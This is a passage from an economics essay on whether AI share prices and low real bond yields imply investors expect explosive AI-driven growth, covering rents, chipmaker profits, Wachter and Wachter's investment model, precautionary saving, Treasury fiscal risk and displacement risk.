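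They are also close to what happened. AI companies gained about $19 trillion in value between November 2022 and November 2025, which by the same arithmetic implies 0.3 points of extra growth if AI companies keep all the new output. The 10-year real yield rose by 0.3 points over the same period. The match is partly luck, since many other things also moved yields. By mid-November 2026 the total rise was 1.4 points, enough for either of the new-output cases at γ = 1, although the war and the Federal Reserve probably caused much of it.

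The $1.35 trillion is a rough figure, and some of the corrections are large:

- Part of the gain has nothing to do with AI, and AI companies earn part of their profit abroad. If a quarter of the gain came from other businesses and a third of the rest from foreign customers (both fractions are only for illustration), the profit to find in the US economy would halve, and so would the extra growth.
- AI companies don't earn the extra profit yet. If it builds up evenly over ten years, investors need it to reach about $1.95 trillion by the tenth year to make up for the wait. That would be just under 5% of GDP by then, and the extra growth becomes 0.5 or 1.4 points.
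- If investors have come to accept a 5% return on AI shares, the required profit drops to $0.8 trillion.

None of these corrections gets anywhere near explosive growth.

### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Goldman Sachs's economists estimated how much profit AI could create and what it would be worth today. In October 2025, Joseph Briggs and colleagues put the present value of the extra US capital revenue at $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, according to *Don't fear the AI bubble* (Edwards, 2025). *Goldman Sachs projects AI $8tn payoff* (investingLive, 2025) attributes the wide range to uncertainty about how fast companies adopt AI and how much it raises productivity.

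Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* that the bank assumes AI could raise productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, eventually leaving US GDP and company earnings roughly 15% higher. Business Insider put the total value to the economy at $20 trillion, so the $8 trillion that goes to companies is 40% of it. At that ratio, the $1.35 trillion in the worked example would correspond to about one percentage point of extra growth a year.

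Briggs and colleagues were examining whether companies were spending too much on AI, and their baseline estimate of $8 trillion was reassuring because it far exceeded planned investment. It was less reassuring about share prices. In November 2025, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, also at Goldman Sachs, compared the estimate with the $19 trillion in market value that AI companies had gained by then, which was already at the top of the estimate's range. Chip companies and private model developers, whose gains are hard to attribute to anything but AI, had together gained more than the $8 trillion baseline.

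By July 2026, Goldman Sachs had raised its baseline estimate by only about $1 trillion, to roughly $9 trillion, while AI companies had gained another $8 trillion in market value.

US corporate earnings are $4.42 trillion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). A 15% increase would add about $660 billion, about half of the $1.35 trillion that the worked example requires. Even if AI companies captured all of it, those profits would be worth about $13 trillion, or $11 trillion if they took ten years to build up. To reach $27 trillion, profits would have to grow by much more than GDP.

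Wilson and Chang similarly argue that faster adoption or bigger productivity gains would raise the estimate, but that the most credible way to justify the share prices is to assume that AI companies earn a larger share of total profits than the average company does in the baseline. They think investors are assuming that the recent shift in earnings will last, that the companies supplying the AI boom will capture much of AI's economic gains, and that profits will keep growing as a share of the whole economy. These assumptions are about how income is divided, and none of them involves 30% growth.

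The comparison of $9 trillion with $27 trillion may overstate the problem, partly because some of the gain has nothing to do with AI. The estimate may also cover too short a period. investingLive describes it as covering income over the next 10 to 15 years. If it stops there, it leaves out a lot, because about half the value of the steady stream in the worked example comes from profits after year 15.

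Wilson and Chang warn that investors might be making two mistakes. One is to add up gains that can't all happen. A chip designer, a model developer and a hyperscaler may each look worth its price, but each company's revenue is partly another's cost, and together they can't collect more than AI's customers pay. The other is to treat a temporary burst of profit as permanent, which is the most obvious concern with chipmakers.

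### Why chipmakers' profits may not last

Part of the profit comes from the way companies account for investment. Suppose that every year hyperscalers buy $100 billion of chips that cost $30 billion to make and last five years. The chipmaker reports its whole $70 billion profit in the year of the sale, while the buyers depreciate each batch over five years, at $20 billion a year.

| Year | Chipmaker's profit ($bn) | Buyers' depreciation ($bn) | Combined effect on profit ($bn) |
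|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 20 | +50 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| 5 | 70 | 100 | −30 |

Total corporate profit rises by $50 billion in the first year, before anyone has sold any AI services. The boost then fades even though spending hasn't fallen. From the fourth year, profits are lower than they would have been without the chips, unless AI services bring in enough revenue to make up the difference. The early boost lasts only if chip purchases keep growing. The "earnings bubble" that worries Goldman Sachs could form this way while price-to-earnings ratios look ordinary.

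Chip sales also depend much more on how fast computing capacity is growing than on how much of it there is. Suppose hyperscalers have 100 units of capacity, replace a fifth of it each year, and expand by half, so they buy 70 units. The next year they start with 150 units. If they expand by only 10%, they buy 15 new units and 30 replacements, for a total of 45, so chip sales fall by more than a third even though capacity still grew.

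The share price depends on how many years the profits last. At a 7% required return, an extra dollar of profit a year for three years is worth about $2.60 today. If that annual profit instead grows at 2% forever, it is worth $20. Wilson and Chang worry that investors can see good earnings for the next two or three years but are guessing about the rest. A major slowdown in AI investment would also affect the rest of the market. In September 2025, Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman Sachs calculated that it could cut the S&P 500's valuation multiple by up to 20%, Fortune (2025) reported.

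The boom may have further to go. In October 2025, Briggs and colleagues put AI investment at less than 1% of US GDP, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms, though companies have sharply raised their spending plans since then. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* also found memory prices and AI chip rental rates near the top of their range since 2022. Rental rates are the more useful evidence because they show what customers will pay to use chips that hyperscalers have already bought.

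### Rents and low interest rates before AI

Rising profits and low real interest rates coexisted for decades before the AI boom. Economists have worked hard to explain how, though the puzzle then was slightly different. Real rates fell substantially after the 1980s, which should have caused an investment boom and lowered the return on capital, but neither happened.

*Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends* (Farhi and Gourio, 2018) fitted a growth model to nine US indicators, comparing their averages for 1984–2000 with those for 2001–16. Between the two periods, the one-year real rate fell from 2.8% to −0.4%, while the stock market's price-dividend ratio rose only from 42 to 50. *Kaldor and Piketty's Facts* (Eggertsson, Robbins and Wold, 2018) compared 1970 with 2015.

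Both studies estimate markups, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. A markup of 1.15 means the price is 15% above that cost. They also look at Tobin's Q, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their capital. Rents raise Q because they add to market value without adding capital.

| | Farhi and Gourio | Eggertsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
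| Markup | 1.08 to 1.15 | 1.11 to 1.23 |
| Rents as a share of income | up 5.5 points | up 8.9 points |
| Labour's share of income | down 4.1 points | down 6.9 points |
| Equity premium | up 2.2 points | up 2.2 points |
| Effect of higher markups alone on Tobin's Q | +1.34 | +0.34 |
| Effect of higher markups alone on the safe real rate | none | none |

The effect of markups matters most for AI. In Farhi and Gourio's model, markups raised the price-earnings ratio by about 5, out of a total rise of 8, but did not contribute to the fall in the safe rate. That rate fell mainly because people saw more risk (1.6 percentage points) and wanted to save more (1.2 points), with slower growth adding about 0.3. So rents can make shares more valuable without changing the interest rate.

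The $27 trillion gain would require extra profit of about 4% of GDP. Farhi and Gourio estimate that rents had already grown by more than that between their two periods, so shareholders who expect this much extra profit from AI are expecting an increase of a size that has happened before in the US, though probably a faster one.

But the zero in the bottom row comes from how the economists built the models. Eggertsson and colleagues explain that higher rents increase the total value of shares for people to hold, which by itself could push interest rates up. Their model treats the whole country as one household, whose demand for assets rises by exactly the same amount. In a life-cycle model like that of Gonzalez and colleagues, where people save for old age, the two increases needn't be equal. The studies therefore show that high rents are compatible with low rates, but not that rents have no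 effect on rates.

Estimates of market power also vary widely. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that average markups rose from 21% above cost in 1980 to 61%, while Eggertsson and colleagues list another estimate of a rise from 10% to 15%. When Eggertsson and colleagues put an earlier version of the high figures into their model, labour's share of income in the model fell by 20 percentage points, about three times the actual fall. Farhi and Gourio found that leaving risk out of their model more than doubles the estimated rise in markups, so some apparent rents may be payment for bearing risk.

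One finding by De Loecker and colleagues fits the AI story well. The median firm's markup did not change, and the average rose because the firms with the highest markups raised them further and gained market share.

AI companies are investing at a record pace, which doesn't fit the usual behavior of firms with market power. Such a firm normally holds back output to keep its price up, and so it invests less. In the model of Eggertsson and colleagues, higher markups cut investment by 1.4% of GDP. Either AI companies expect to sell a great deal of new output, or they are spending heavily to win a monopoly that most of them won't get. In the second case, the spending uses up some of the monopoly rents.

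### What recent data show

If AI profits came mostly from other firms, those firms' earnings and share prices should fall. If the profits came from workers, labour's share of income should fall as pay lags behind productivity. If AI were producing a lot of new output, productivity growth should speed up.

Other firms are doing fine. Hyperscalers and AI infrastructure companies increased their earnings by 54% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and accounted for about half of the S&P 500's earnings growth, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Open Magazine. But earnings in the wider group of companies, leaving out energy, also grew by 14%. Share gains have spread as well. Peter Oppenheimer's team at Goldman Sachs found that since 2025 returns have broadened across sectors and regions, after fifteen years in which US and technology shares led, as Investing.com's *Goldman: The real AI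 risk is an earnings bubble, not valuations* (2026) reported. That is poor evidence for the idea that AI companies are living off everyone else's profits. (Some of these other firms sell equipment and power to data centres, so they are partly AI companies too.)

EconoTimes reported that total corporate earnings grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while GDP grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation. Earnings reached 13.4% of GDP, which implies they were about 11.5% a year earlier. They rose by roughly $830 billion over the year, more than half of the $1.35 trillion.

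Workers got little of the gain. Output per hour rose by 2.4% over the year, while real hourly pay rose by only 0.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell from 53.7% in the first quarter to 52.8% in the second, a record low according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). In the third quarter it fell again to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The average worker's pay still rose, so AI companies haven't literally taken income from workers, but workers have missed out on most of the increase. Not all of this can be blamed on AI, because GDN Online points out that labour's share has been falling for decades as unions weakened and well-paid work moved abroad.

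Growth looks healthy and ordinary. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), but one strong quarter is weak evidence about the trend. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost exactly the average since 1947.

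The economy is growing at a normal pace and profits account for an unusually large share of the growth, as the rents explanation predicts. But a building boom would produce the same figures in its early years, when chipmakers have reported their profits and the buyers have not yet deducted most of the cost from theirs. We can't tell lasting rents from temporary ones until the spending slows.

### Would competition erode the rents?

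Wilson and Chang leave open how well barriers to entry will protect today's leaders. These barriers vary a lot by type of company. A chipmaker's rivals need years of design work and access to a few advanced factories, while a hyperscaler's need enormous amounts of money and electricity.

Model developers are probably the most exposed to competition, because anyone can download and run open-weight models. The best of these are some months behind the leading private models. Suppose a task costs $1 in computing and the leading developer charges $5 for it. Once an open-weight model can do the task equally well, any cloud company can offer it for a little over $1, and the developer loses nearly all of its $4 rent. It can charge a premium again only by releasing a better model.

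The customer either keeps the $4 as profit or passes it on through lower prices, and people will use AI for more things at $1 than at $5. Open-weight models may help chipmakers and hyperscalers, because cheaper AI needs just as much computing for each task. This competition should lower the value of model developers while leaving total consumption the same or higher. If anything, real yields should rise, so price movements around open-weight releases can be used to test the explanation.

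Competition would also raise the profit needed to justify today's share prices, because the $1.35 trillion figure assumed that profits never erode. In the model of Eggertsson and colleagues, about 5.7% of firms a year go bankrupt or lose their products' place to a competitor. If AI rents disappeared at that rate, the required return net of growth would rise from 5% to 10.7%, and a $27 trillion gain would require $2.9 trillion of extra profit a year, nearly 9% of GDP. If all of that profit were new output arriving over ten years, growth would have to rise by 0.8 percentage points a year, or by 2.3 points if AI companies kept only a third of the new output. At γ = 1, the 10-year real yield would have to rise by the same amounts, and it has risen only 1.4 points since November 2022. Investors who believe that AI's gains will be widely shared and its profits quickly competed away should therefore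 find today's AI shares too expensive, today's real yields too low, or both.

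## Could investors expect fast growth and still accept low yields on safe bonds?

Investors could expect fast growth on average and still accept a low yield on safe bonds if they were unsure enough of getting that growth. A safe bond pays the same whether or not an AI boom arrives, so its payout is worth most to them if the boom doesn't come. In the rule for the safe real rate, the term −½γ²σ² accounts for this uncertainty. It lowered the rate by only 0.08 of a percentage point for ordinary consumption growth, but AI might make the effect much bigger.

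### How much uncertainty would it take?

Suppose investors come to expect growth of 5% a year instead of 2%. At γ = 2, this adds 6 percentage points to the safe rate. For the variance term to cancel that increase, the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth would have to rise from 2% to about 17%. Consumption in rich countries varies far less than that in peacetime.

Uncertainty about the trend lowers yields more, because mistakes about it add up year after year. If average growth over the next T years has a standard deviation of s, the term becomes −½γ²s²T. The table shows how many percentage points yields would rise if expected growth went from 2% to 5%, with an s of 3 points.

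| Bond | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | +2.6 | +4.2 | +5.0 |
| 30-year | +1.7 | +0.6 | −3.2 |

At γ = 2, investors could more than double the growth they expect and the 30-year real yield would rise by just 0.6 points. But the 10-year yield would rise by much more than that, and the actual pattern is the opposite. Between November 2022 and August 2026 the 10-year yield rose by 0.9 points and the 30-year by 1.4. (A boom that investors expect only in the late 2030s could still fit.)

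The bell curve behind these figures also includes a 16% chance that growth turns out below the old 2%, and a 5% chance that the economy shrinks over the whole period. Much of the bond's extra value comes from those bad outcomes. If AI can only make people richer, an extra dollar is never worth more to them than it would have been without AI, so under the simple rule the bond can't become more valuable. Uncertainty about how much richer they will be can make yields rise less, but yields fall only if investors fear that AI will make them poorer, for instance by taking their jobs while others gain.

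A chance of a boom raises the expected return on shares much more than the yield on safe bonds. Suppose there is a 4% chance that everybody's consumption doubles next year and a 96% chance that nothing changes, with γ = 3 and no impatience. An extra dollar in the boom is worth an eighth of a dollar today. A bond that pays $1 either way costs 96.5 cents and returns 3.6%. A share that pays $1 normally and $2 in the boom costs 97 cents and pays $1.04 on average, an expected return of 7.2%.

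If the boom instead multiplies consumption and dividends by ten, the bond's return rises only to 4.2%, because its payment in the boom was already worth so little. The share's expected return rises to 42%. However large the boom, the safe rate can't rise much above the 4% chance of a boom. The return on shares has no such limit, because shareholders get their biggest payments in the boom, when they need the money least.

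### From data centres to growth forecasts

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, quantify this idea. They use capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to infer managers' beliefs about how productive AI is, then ask what that would mean for growth, interest rates and the equity premium.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
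|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($bn) | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For comparison, telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The five companies' shares of GDP are approximate because they also build abroad. Most of the 2026 total comes from the companies' own forecasts. None has given a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's total from contracts and other filings. For example, Microsoft's data centre leases that had not yet started grew from $93 billion to $197 billion in the nine months to March 2026.

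A company that maximises profit keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return its investors require. In the model, if AI capital becomes three times as productive, companies should have three times as much of it. Wachter and Wachter can therefore use the amount of capital companies are buying to infer how productive their managers must expect it to be, and the required return cancels out of the calculation.

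They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so spending of $155 billion a year was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion before the boom. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies spend $2,452 billion. If productivity rose x-fold just before 2024, that money has to replace a year's depreciation on the old stock, expand the stock to 620x, and then replace three years' depreciation on the larger stock:

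2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x)

The solution is x = 2.7, where x is the productivity of AI capital alone. In the model, AI produced only about 3.1% of output before the boom, so multiplying AI's output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP.

In the model, growth after 2027 depends on whether there are more breakthroughs. There is a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and a 50% chance of one in 2030.

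| Further booms | Probability | Total rise in AI productivity | Extra GDP growth by 2030 (points) | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7-fold | 5 | 8% |
| One | 50% | 7.2-fold | 20 | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 19.5-fold | 58 | 39% |

The growth is cumulative and comes on top of ordinary growth. Its probability-weighted average is about 26 percentage points. Wachter and Wachter call the last case the "singularity", in which AI adds about 8 points a year. That would be extremely fast, but still far below the 30% benchmark for transformative AI.

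The probability of a boom after 2030 is estimated from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06%. Adding an assumed equity premium of 5 points to the 30-year real yield of 2.7% gives a required return of roughly 8%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year to justify the price. Each boom raises AI productivity by 170%, so a 4% yearly chance of a boom gives average growth of about 7%.

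That is also the model's expected growth rate for the whole economy in the very long run, once AI makes up nearly all of it. But the average describes a typical year poorly. In 44% of the simulated paths from 2030 to 2050, no booms occur.

### A small rise in the safe rate

With risk aversion of 3 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1, Wachter and Wachter find that the safe real rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about 3 points. This combination of a small rise in the safe rate and a larger rise in the premium depends on how much of the economy AI takes over. All the AI rows in this table use a 4% yearly chance of a boom.

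| AI's share of output | Safe real rate (%) | Equity premium (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | 3.63 | 0.39 |
| 8% | 3.81 | 0.42 |
| 19% | 4.00 | 0.55 |
| 39% | 4.18 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 4.16 | 3.53 |

The 3-point rise in the premium appears only in the bottom row, where AI is the entire economy. When AI is 8% or 19% of the economy, the safe rate rises by more than the premium does. Small booms add little to the premium because they don't make people rich enough to stop caring about an extra dollar. Doubling the size of a small boom roughly doubles its effect on expected growth but quadruples its effect on the premium.

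In the bottom row, AI adds 3.7 percentage points a year to expected growth, and shareholders' expected return rises by the same amount. Risk aversion determines how much of that increase is in the safe rate and how much is in the equity premium. At a risk aversion of 1, the safe rate rises by about 2 points. At 6, almost all of the increase is in the premium.

Because returns rise by the same amount as growth, the price of the whole market relative to consumption doesn't change. So the model can explain why an AI boom might leave bond yields low, but not why investors would pay more for each dollar of the market's dividends. Without AI, the model's equity premium is only 0.4 percentage points, compared with Cochrane's illustrative 8, which is a reason not to take its exact figures too seriously. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that most models of this kind fail in some respect.

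### Are the managers right?

The 2.7 is an estimate of what managers believe, and it can be treated as a forecast only if they are investing sensibly. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter, who teaches finance at the Wharton School, called that condition an assumption made in advance. She thinks the largest companies have allocated capital quite well over the past 20 years. The interviewer, Teddy Downey, disagreed, pointing to Meta's spending on the metaverse and arguing that many of these companies had grown by buying competitors.

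A race to dominate the market could also produce too much investment, even if every manager acts sensibly. Each company may be building as though it will be the only survivor, though at most one can be right. On that assumption, Amazon's spending implies a 2.0-fold jump in productivity, Alphabet's a 3.1-fold jump and Oracle's a 6.1-fold jump.

Even if the managers are right, the figure depends on other assumptions. It falls to 2.2 if AI capital depreciates by 15% a year instead of 25%. If companies do most of their catching up near the end of the period, as the spending data suggest, it rises to between 3.4 and 5.0, according to Wachter and Wachter's slides. If some of today's spending is preparation for future breakthroughs, the boom that has already happened must be smaller.

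The model also assumes that competition eliminates rents, so it is hard to combine with an explanation of share prices that relies on them. A company with market power would invest less, so the same spending would imply an even bigger productivity jump.

Whether bond investors agree with the managers matters more for the bond puzzle. If they think much of the $2.5 trillion is being wasted, they have no reason to demand higher yields, and explaining the low yields doesn't require an elaborate theory of risk.

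### Where the probabilities come from

The 50% chance of another boom is an assumption. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that "nobody knows" and that a coin flip is the best way to model that. A coin flip gives the greatest uncertainty about whether a boom happens, but the choice of probability also affects expected growth. With a 10% chance in each year instead, average extra growth by 2030 would be about 8 or 9 points, about a third of the 26 points in the model.

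The two-year limit is partly a convenience as well. If the 50% chance went on forever, the value of future profits would be infinite.

The 4% yearly chance of an AI boom after 2030 at least comes from data, but the calculation relies on the S&P 500 being correctly priced, which is part of what we want to find out. It also attributes all 7 percentage points of dividend growth to AI booms. If ordinary growth supplies 2.5 points, the figure used elsewhere in the model, booms need to supply only 4.5, and their yearly probability falls to about 2.7%. Counting share buybacks would lower it further, because they also return cash to shareholders but aren't included in the dividend yield.

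A bigger problem is that the half-point rise applies to the safe rate after 2030, when a boom has a 4% chance each year, whereas someone who buys a 10-year bond now will hold it through the two coin flips. Under the same preferences, the three scenarios would raise the 10-year real yield by roughly 1.2 to 1.7 points, depending on how much of the first boom has already reached the economy. The yield rose 1.4 points, from an average of 1.5% in November 2022 to 2.9% by mid-November 2026. Investors could therefore hold something like these beliefs, though the war with Iran and the Federal Reserve probably account for much of the rise.

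### Why the elasticity matters so much

In the simple rule, a risk aversion of 3 implies an elasticity of one-third. Wachter and Wachter use recursive preferences, which separate the two, so they can keep risk aversion at 3 and set the elasticity at 1. Precautionary saving is then strong, while expected growth has a fairly weak effect on interest rates.

The next table shows how much a 4% yearly chance of a boom changes the safe rate, in percentage points, at other elasticities. The changes are calculated with the standard formula for recursive preferences. The middle column uses the 93% jump in consumption from the model's extreme case, and the last column uses a sevenfold jump.

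| Elasticity | Consumption rises 93% | Consumption rises sevenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the simple rule) | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | +2.1 |
| 0.7 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The first row is close to the earlier rule of thumb that long real rates rise by roughly the yearly chance of transformative AI. In the fourth row, at an elasticity of 1, a 4% yearly chance of becoming seven times richer raises average growth by 24 percentage points a year but barely changes the safe rate. Investors this averse to risk give the boom so little weight that the chance of it hardly makes them feel richer, so they go on saving as before.

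Investors could in principle expect enormous growth on average and still accept a low yield on safe bonds, but they would then require a much higher return on shares. In the sevenfold case, the equity premium rises by about 21 points, whatever the elasticity. It's hard to believe that many shareholders require that much extra return each year.

Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that his paper's best estimate of the elasticity was 0.7. At that value, the safe rate rises by about one percentage point in either column. The historical evidence can't show how people would respond to a small chance of a huge boom. Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds went with faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. But that pattern also fits Wachter and Wachter's model, in which steady growth that everyone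 expects raises the safe rate one for one.

The risk explanation also works only if the boom is unlikely. As investors become more confident that it is coming, they see less chance of needing the bond, so the safe rate has to rise. Someone who sees a 90% chance of explosive growth within ten years can't use risk to explain why the 10-year real yield was only 2.9% in mid-November 2026.

### Would a boom make Treasury bonds safer?

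The reasoning so far assumes that government bonds are perfectly safe. Lustig (2026) argues that investors now price US Treasuries as risky. Investors would normally have rushed into Treasuries when COVID-19 hit markets in March 2020, but the 10-year yield rose by 68 basis points in eight trading days.

If yields include compensation for the risk that the government won't manage its debt, faster growth could lower them by making the debt easier to carry. Lustig, Kung and Paron apply this argument to AI in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They start from the primary surplus, which is the government's tax revenue minus its spending on everything except interest. Over the long run, investors rely on those surpluses for repayment.

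Economic growth affects federal revenue much more than mandatory spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, productivity growth that is 0.1 points lower each year for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than incomes because people move into higher tax brackets. Medicare spending depends mostly on how many people turn 65. Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, so the program's spending takes decades to catch up with faster growth.

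By this calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year raises the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of its $32 trillion market value. For debt with an average life of around six years, that gain corresponds to a fall in yields of about 70 basis points. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would hold the debt to 124% of GDP in 2055, instead of 172%.

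I find the direction of this effect more convincing than its size. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the same effect could lower Treasury yields by 20 to 40 basis points if growth rose by two percentage points. Lustig and his colleagues' estimate is at least 35 times as large per point of growth.

The difference arises largely because Lustig, Kung and Paron value the debt as if its owners were entitled to every future surplus, much as shareholders are to profits. Their half-point case raises the value of the debt by 20%, which by the same conversion would cut yields by about 3.5 points. But a bond promises fixed payments, so bondholders receive nothing extra if surpluses exceed what the government needs to make those payments.

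Holders of ordinary Treasuries could also gain if better public finances lowered inflation, because their fixed payments would buy more, but holders of TIPS would not, because their payments follow prices. A more detailed breakdown of the 0.1-point case puts the total fall in yields at 101 basis points instead of 70, and attributes 39 of the 101 to lower expected inflation. The fall in a real yield would not include those 39 basis points.

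Bondholders also have to hope that politicians don't spend the windfall. Lustig and his colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that an exceptional productivity shock could reduce deficits by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that side effects of AI, such as longer lives, could offset more than half of the improvement. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), projections by the Budget Lab at Yale show debt leveling off relative to GDP in the most optimistic scenario, where productivity grows strongly without mass unemployment.

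Even if AI eliminated fiscal risk, today's Treasury yields would be too low to fit expectations of explosive growth. A Treasury yield is roughly the default-free rate plus compensation for fiscal risk, minus a small discount that investors accept because Treasuries are easy to trade and borrow against. AI could reduce the compensation for fiscal risk to zero, but no further. If investors confidently expected 30% growth, the default-free rate would be 31% at γ = 1, and removing the compensation for fiscal risk wouldn't bring the Treasury yield down to 3%.

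### The neutral rate rises too

Faster growth should also raise the neutral rate, the short-term real interest rate that economists expect once temporary shocks have faded. Halperin thinks people often forget this when they hope AI will solve the government's debt problem. He told the Mercatus Center that growth makes existing debt easier to repay, but that the average Treasury matures in about six years and the government then has to borrow again at the new rate. If the elasticity is 1, the rate rises as much as growth, so new debt is no easier to sustain. At 0.7, each extra point of growth raises the rate by about 1.4 points, so new debt becomes harder to sustain.

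Lustig, Kung and Paron already allow for part of this. Their $1.3 trillion gain assumes that real rates eventually rise about one for one with growth. Without that assumption, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. If rates rose by 1.4 points for each point of growth, it would be about $0.8 trillion.

A reader of The Two Cents, the newsletter that published their essay, suggested that the two effects could show up at different maturities. Short-term rates would rise with the neutral rate, while better public finances held long-term yields down. But the gap between the 10-year and 30-year real yields has widened, from about 0.1 percentage points in November 2022 to 0.6 in August 2026. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that precautionary saving and better fiscal expectations could instead lower the neutral rate itself for a while, even if AI raises growth in the long run.

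The last productivity boom supports Halperin. According to Klein (2026), it began about thirty years ago and lasted roughly eight years, with output per hour growing 3.6% a year, up from 1.7% before. The federal government was running large surpluses by the end of the 1990s, so the boom was close to an ideal test of whether growth and sound finances push real yields down. But the 10-year TIPS yield peaked at 4.4%.

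### Is economic growth one thing?

The economist Tyler Cowen has predicted that AI will raise real interest rates, because companies will need so much capital and because capital will become more productive. But he also published Nicholas Decker's objection to the standard argument in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution.

Decker objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People can consume more of the same goods, or they can get better goods and entirely new ones. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. Decker argues that if goods improve enormously while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, so the approach of very advanced AI could lower interest rates.

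Better quality alone doesn't have that effect in general. Suppose a person who spends C on goods of quality q gets satisfaction from q × C. An extra dollar is then worth q^(1−γ) × C^(−γ) to them. If quality improves by h a year and spending grows by g, the safe rate without risk is

r = ρ + γg + (γ − 1)h

With quality improving by 10% a year and no growth in spending, the rate falls by 5 points at γ = 0.5, stays the same at γ = 1 and rises by 10 points at γ = 2. Better goods make each extra dollar go further, but they also leave people more satisfied with what they already have, and at γ above 1 the second effect is stronger. (Official price indexes count some improvements in quality as lower prices. Those improvements show up as ordinary growth, and the ordinary rule applies to them.)

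The objection is stronger for goods that create new wants. A treatment that added twenty healthy years to someone's life could make money more valuable to them than anything on sale today does. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a forum post that makes the same objection, agreed that longer lives could have this effect. But the commenter thought that new goods had historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar as people got richer, without reversing it.

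Thirty years of explosive growth at 30% a year, compounded continuously as in the earlier tables, would make people about 8,000 times richer. At γ = 1, an extra dollar would then be worth about 1/8,000 as much to them. To keep the 30-year rate from rising at all, new goods would have to make that dollar thousands of times more valuable to them than it would otherwise be. Life extension probably wouldn't have that effect unless its price rose about as fast as incomes. Incomes would double in less than three years, so most people could pay for the treatment when it arrived, whether or not they had saved for it.

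## What if AI enriches some owners and leaves most savers behind?

AI could make the economy much richer but leave most savers poorer, because machines do their work and other people own the machines. The explanations so far have mostly left out this possibility by treating investors as one group that shares in whatever the economy produces. Savers who expect to become poorer will value a dollar in that future more than a dollar today. A safe bond pays the same whether or not that future arrives, so they will accept a lower yield on it. An AI share is more attractive still, because it pays most in the future they fear. The same fear can therefore raise AI share prices and lower safe yields.

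If an AI boom leaves savers poorer, the discount factor m is high when AI shares pay most, so investors will pay extra for the shares, as they do for insurance. This reverses the effect of risk in the previous section, where a boom made everybody richer and investors demanded a higher return for holding shares.

### Whose growth matters?

Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan studied this kind of risk well before the AI boom, in *Displacement risk and asset returns* (2012). They argued that innovation cuts the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Part of the gain goes to people who haven't yet started their companies, or haven't been born, so today's investors can't buy a share of it in advance. They find that this "displacement risk" helps explain why the equity premium is high, and why shares that are expensive relative to the company's assets tend to earn less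 than cheap ones.

Even owning the whole stock market doesn't fully protect savers. An index fund holds existing companies and must sell a little of each to buy any new company that joins the index. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) found that dividends per share of the S&P 500 grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than total US dividends.

In their model, a tiny part of the population receives all the valuable new firms. If total consumption grows at g and the newcomers take u of that growth each year, everyone else's consumption grows at g − u. Without risk, the rule for the safe real rate becomes

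r = ρ + γ(g − u)

Suppose AI raises growth from 2% to 5% and newcomers take the extra 3 points. The safe rate doesn't change, whatever the value of γ. Savers don't have to get poorer for this to happen. Bond yields can stay modest during fast growth as long as the people who set bond prices expect to miss out on that growth.

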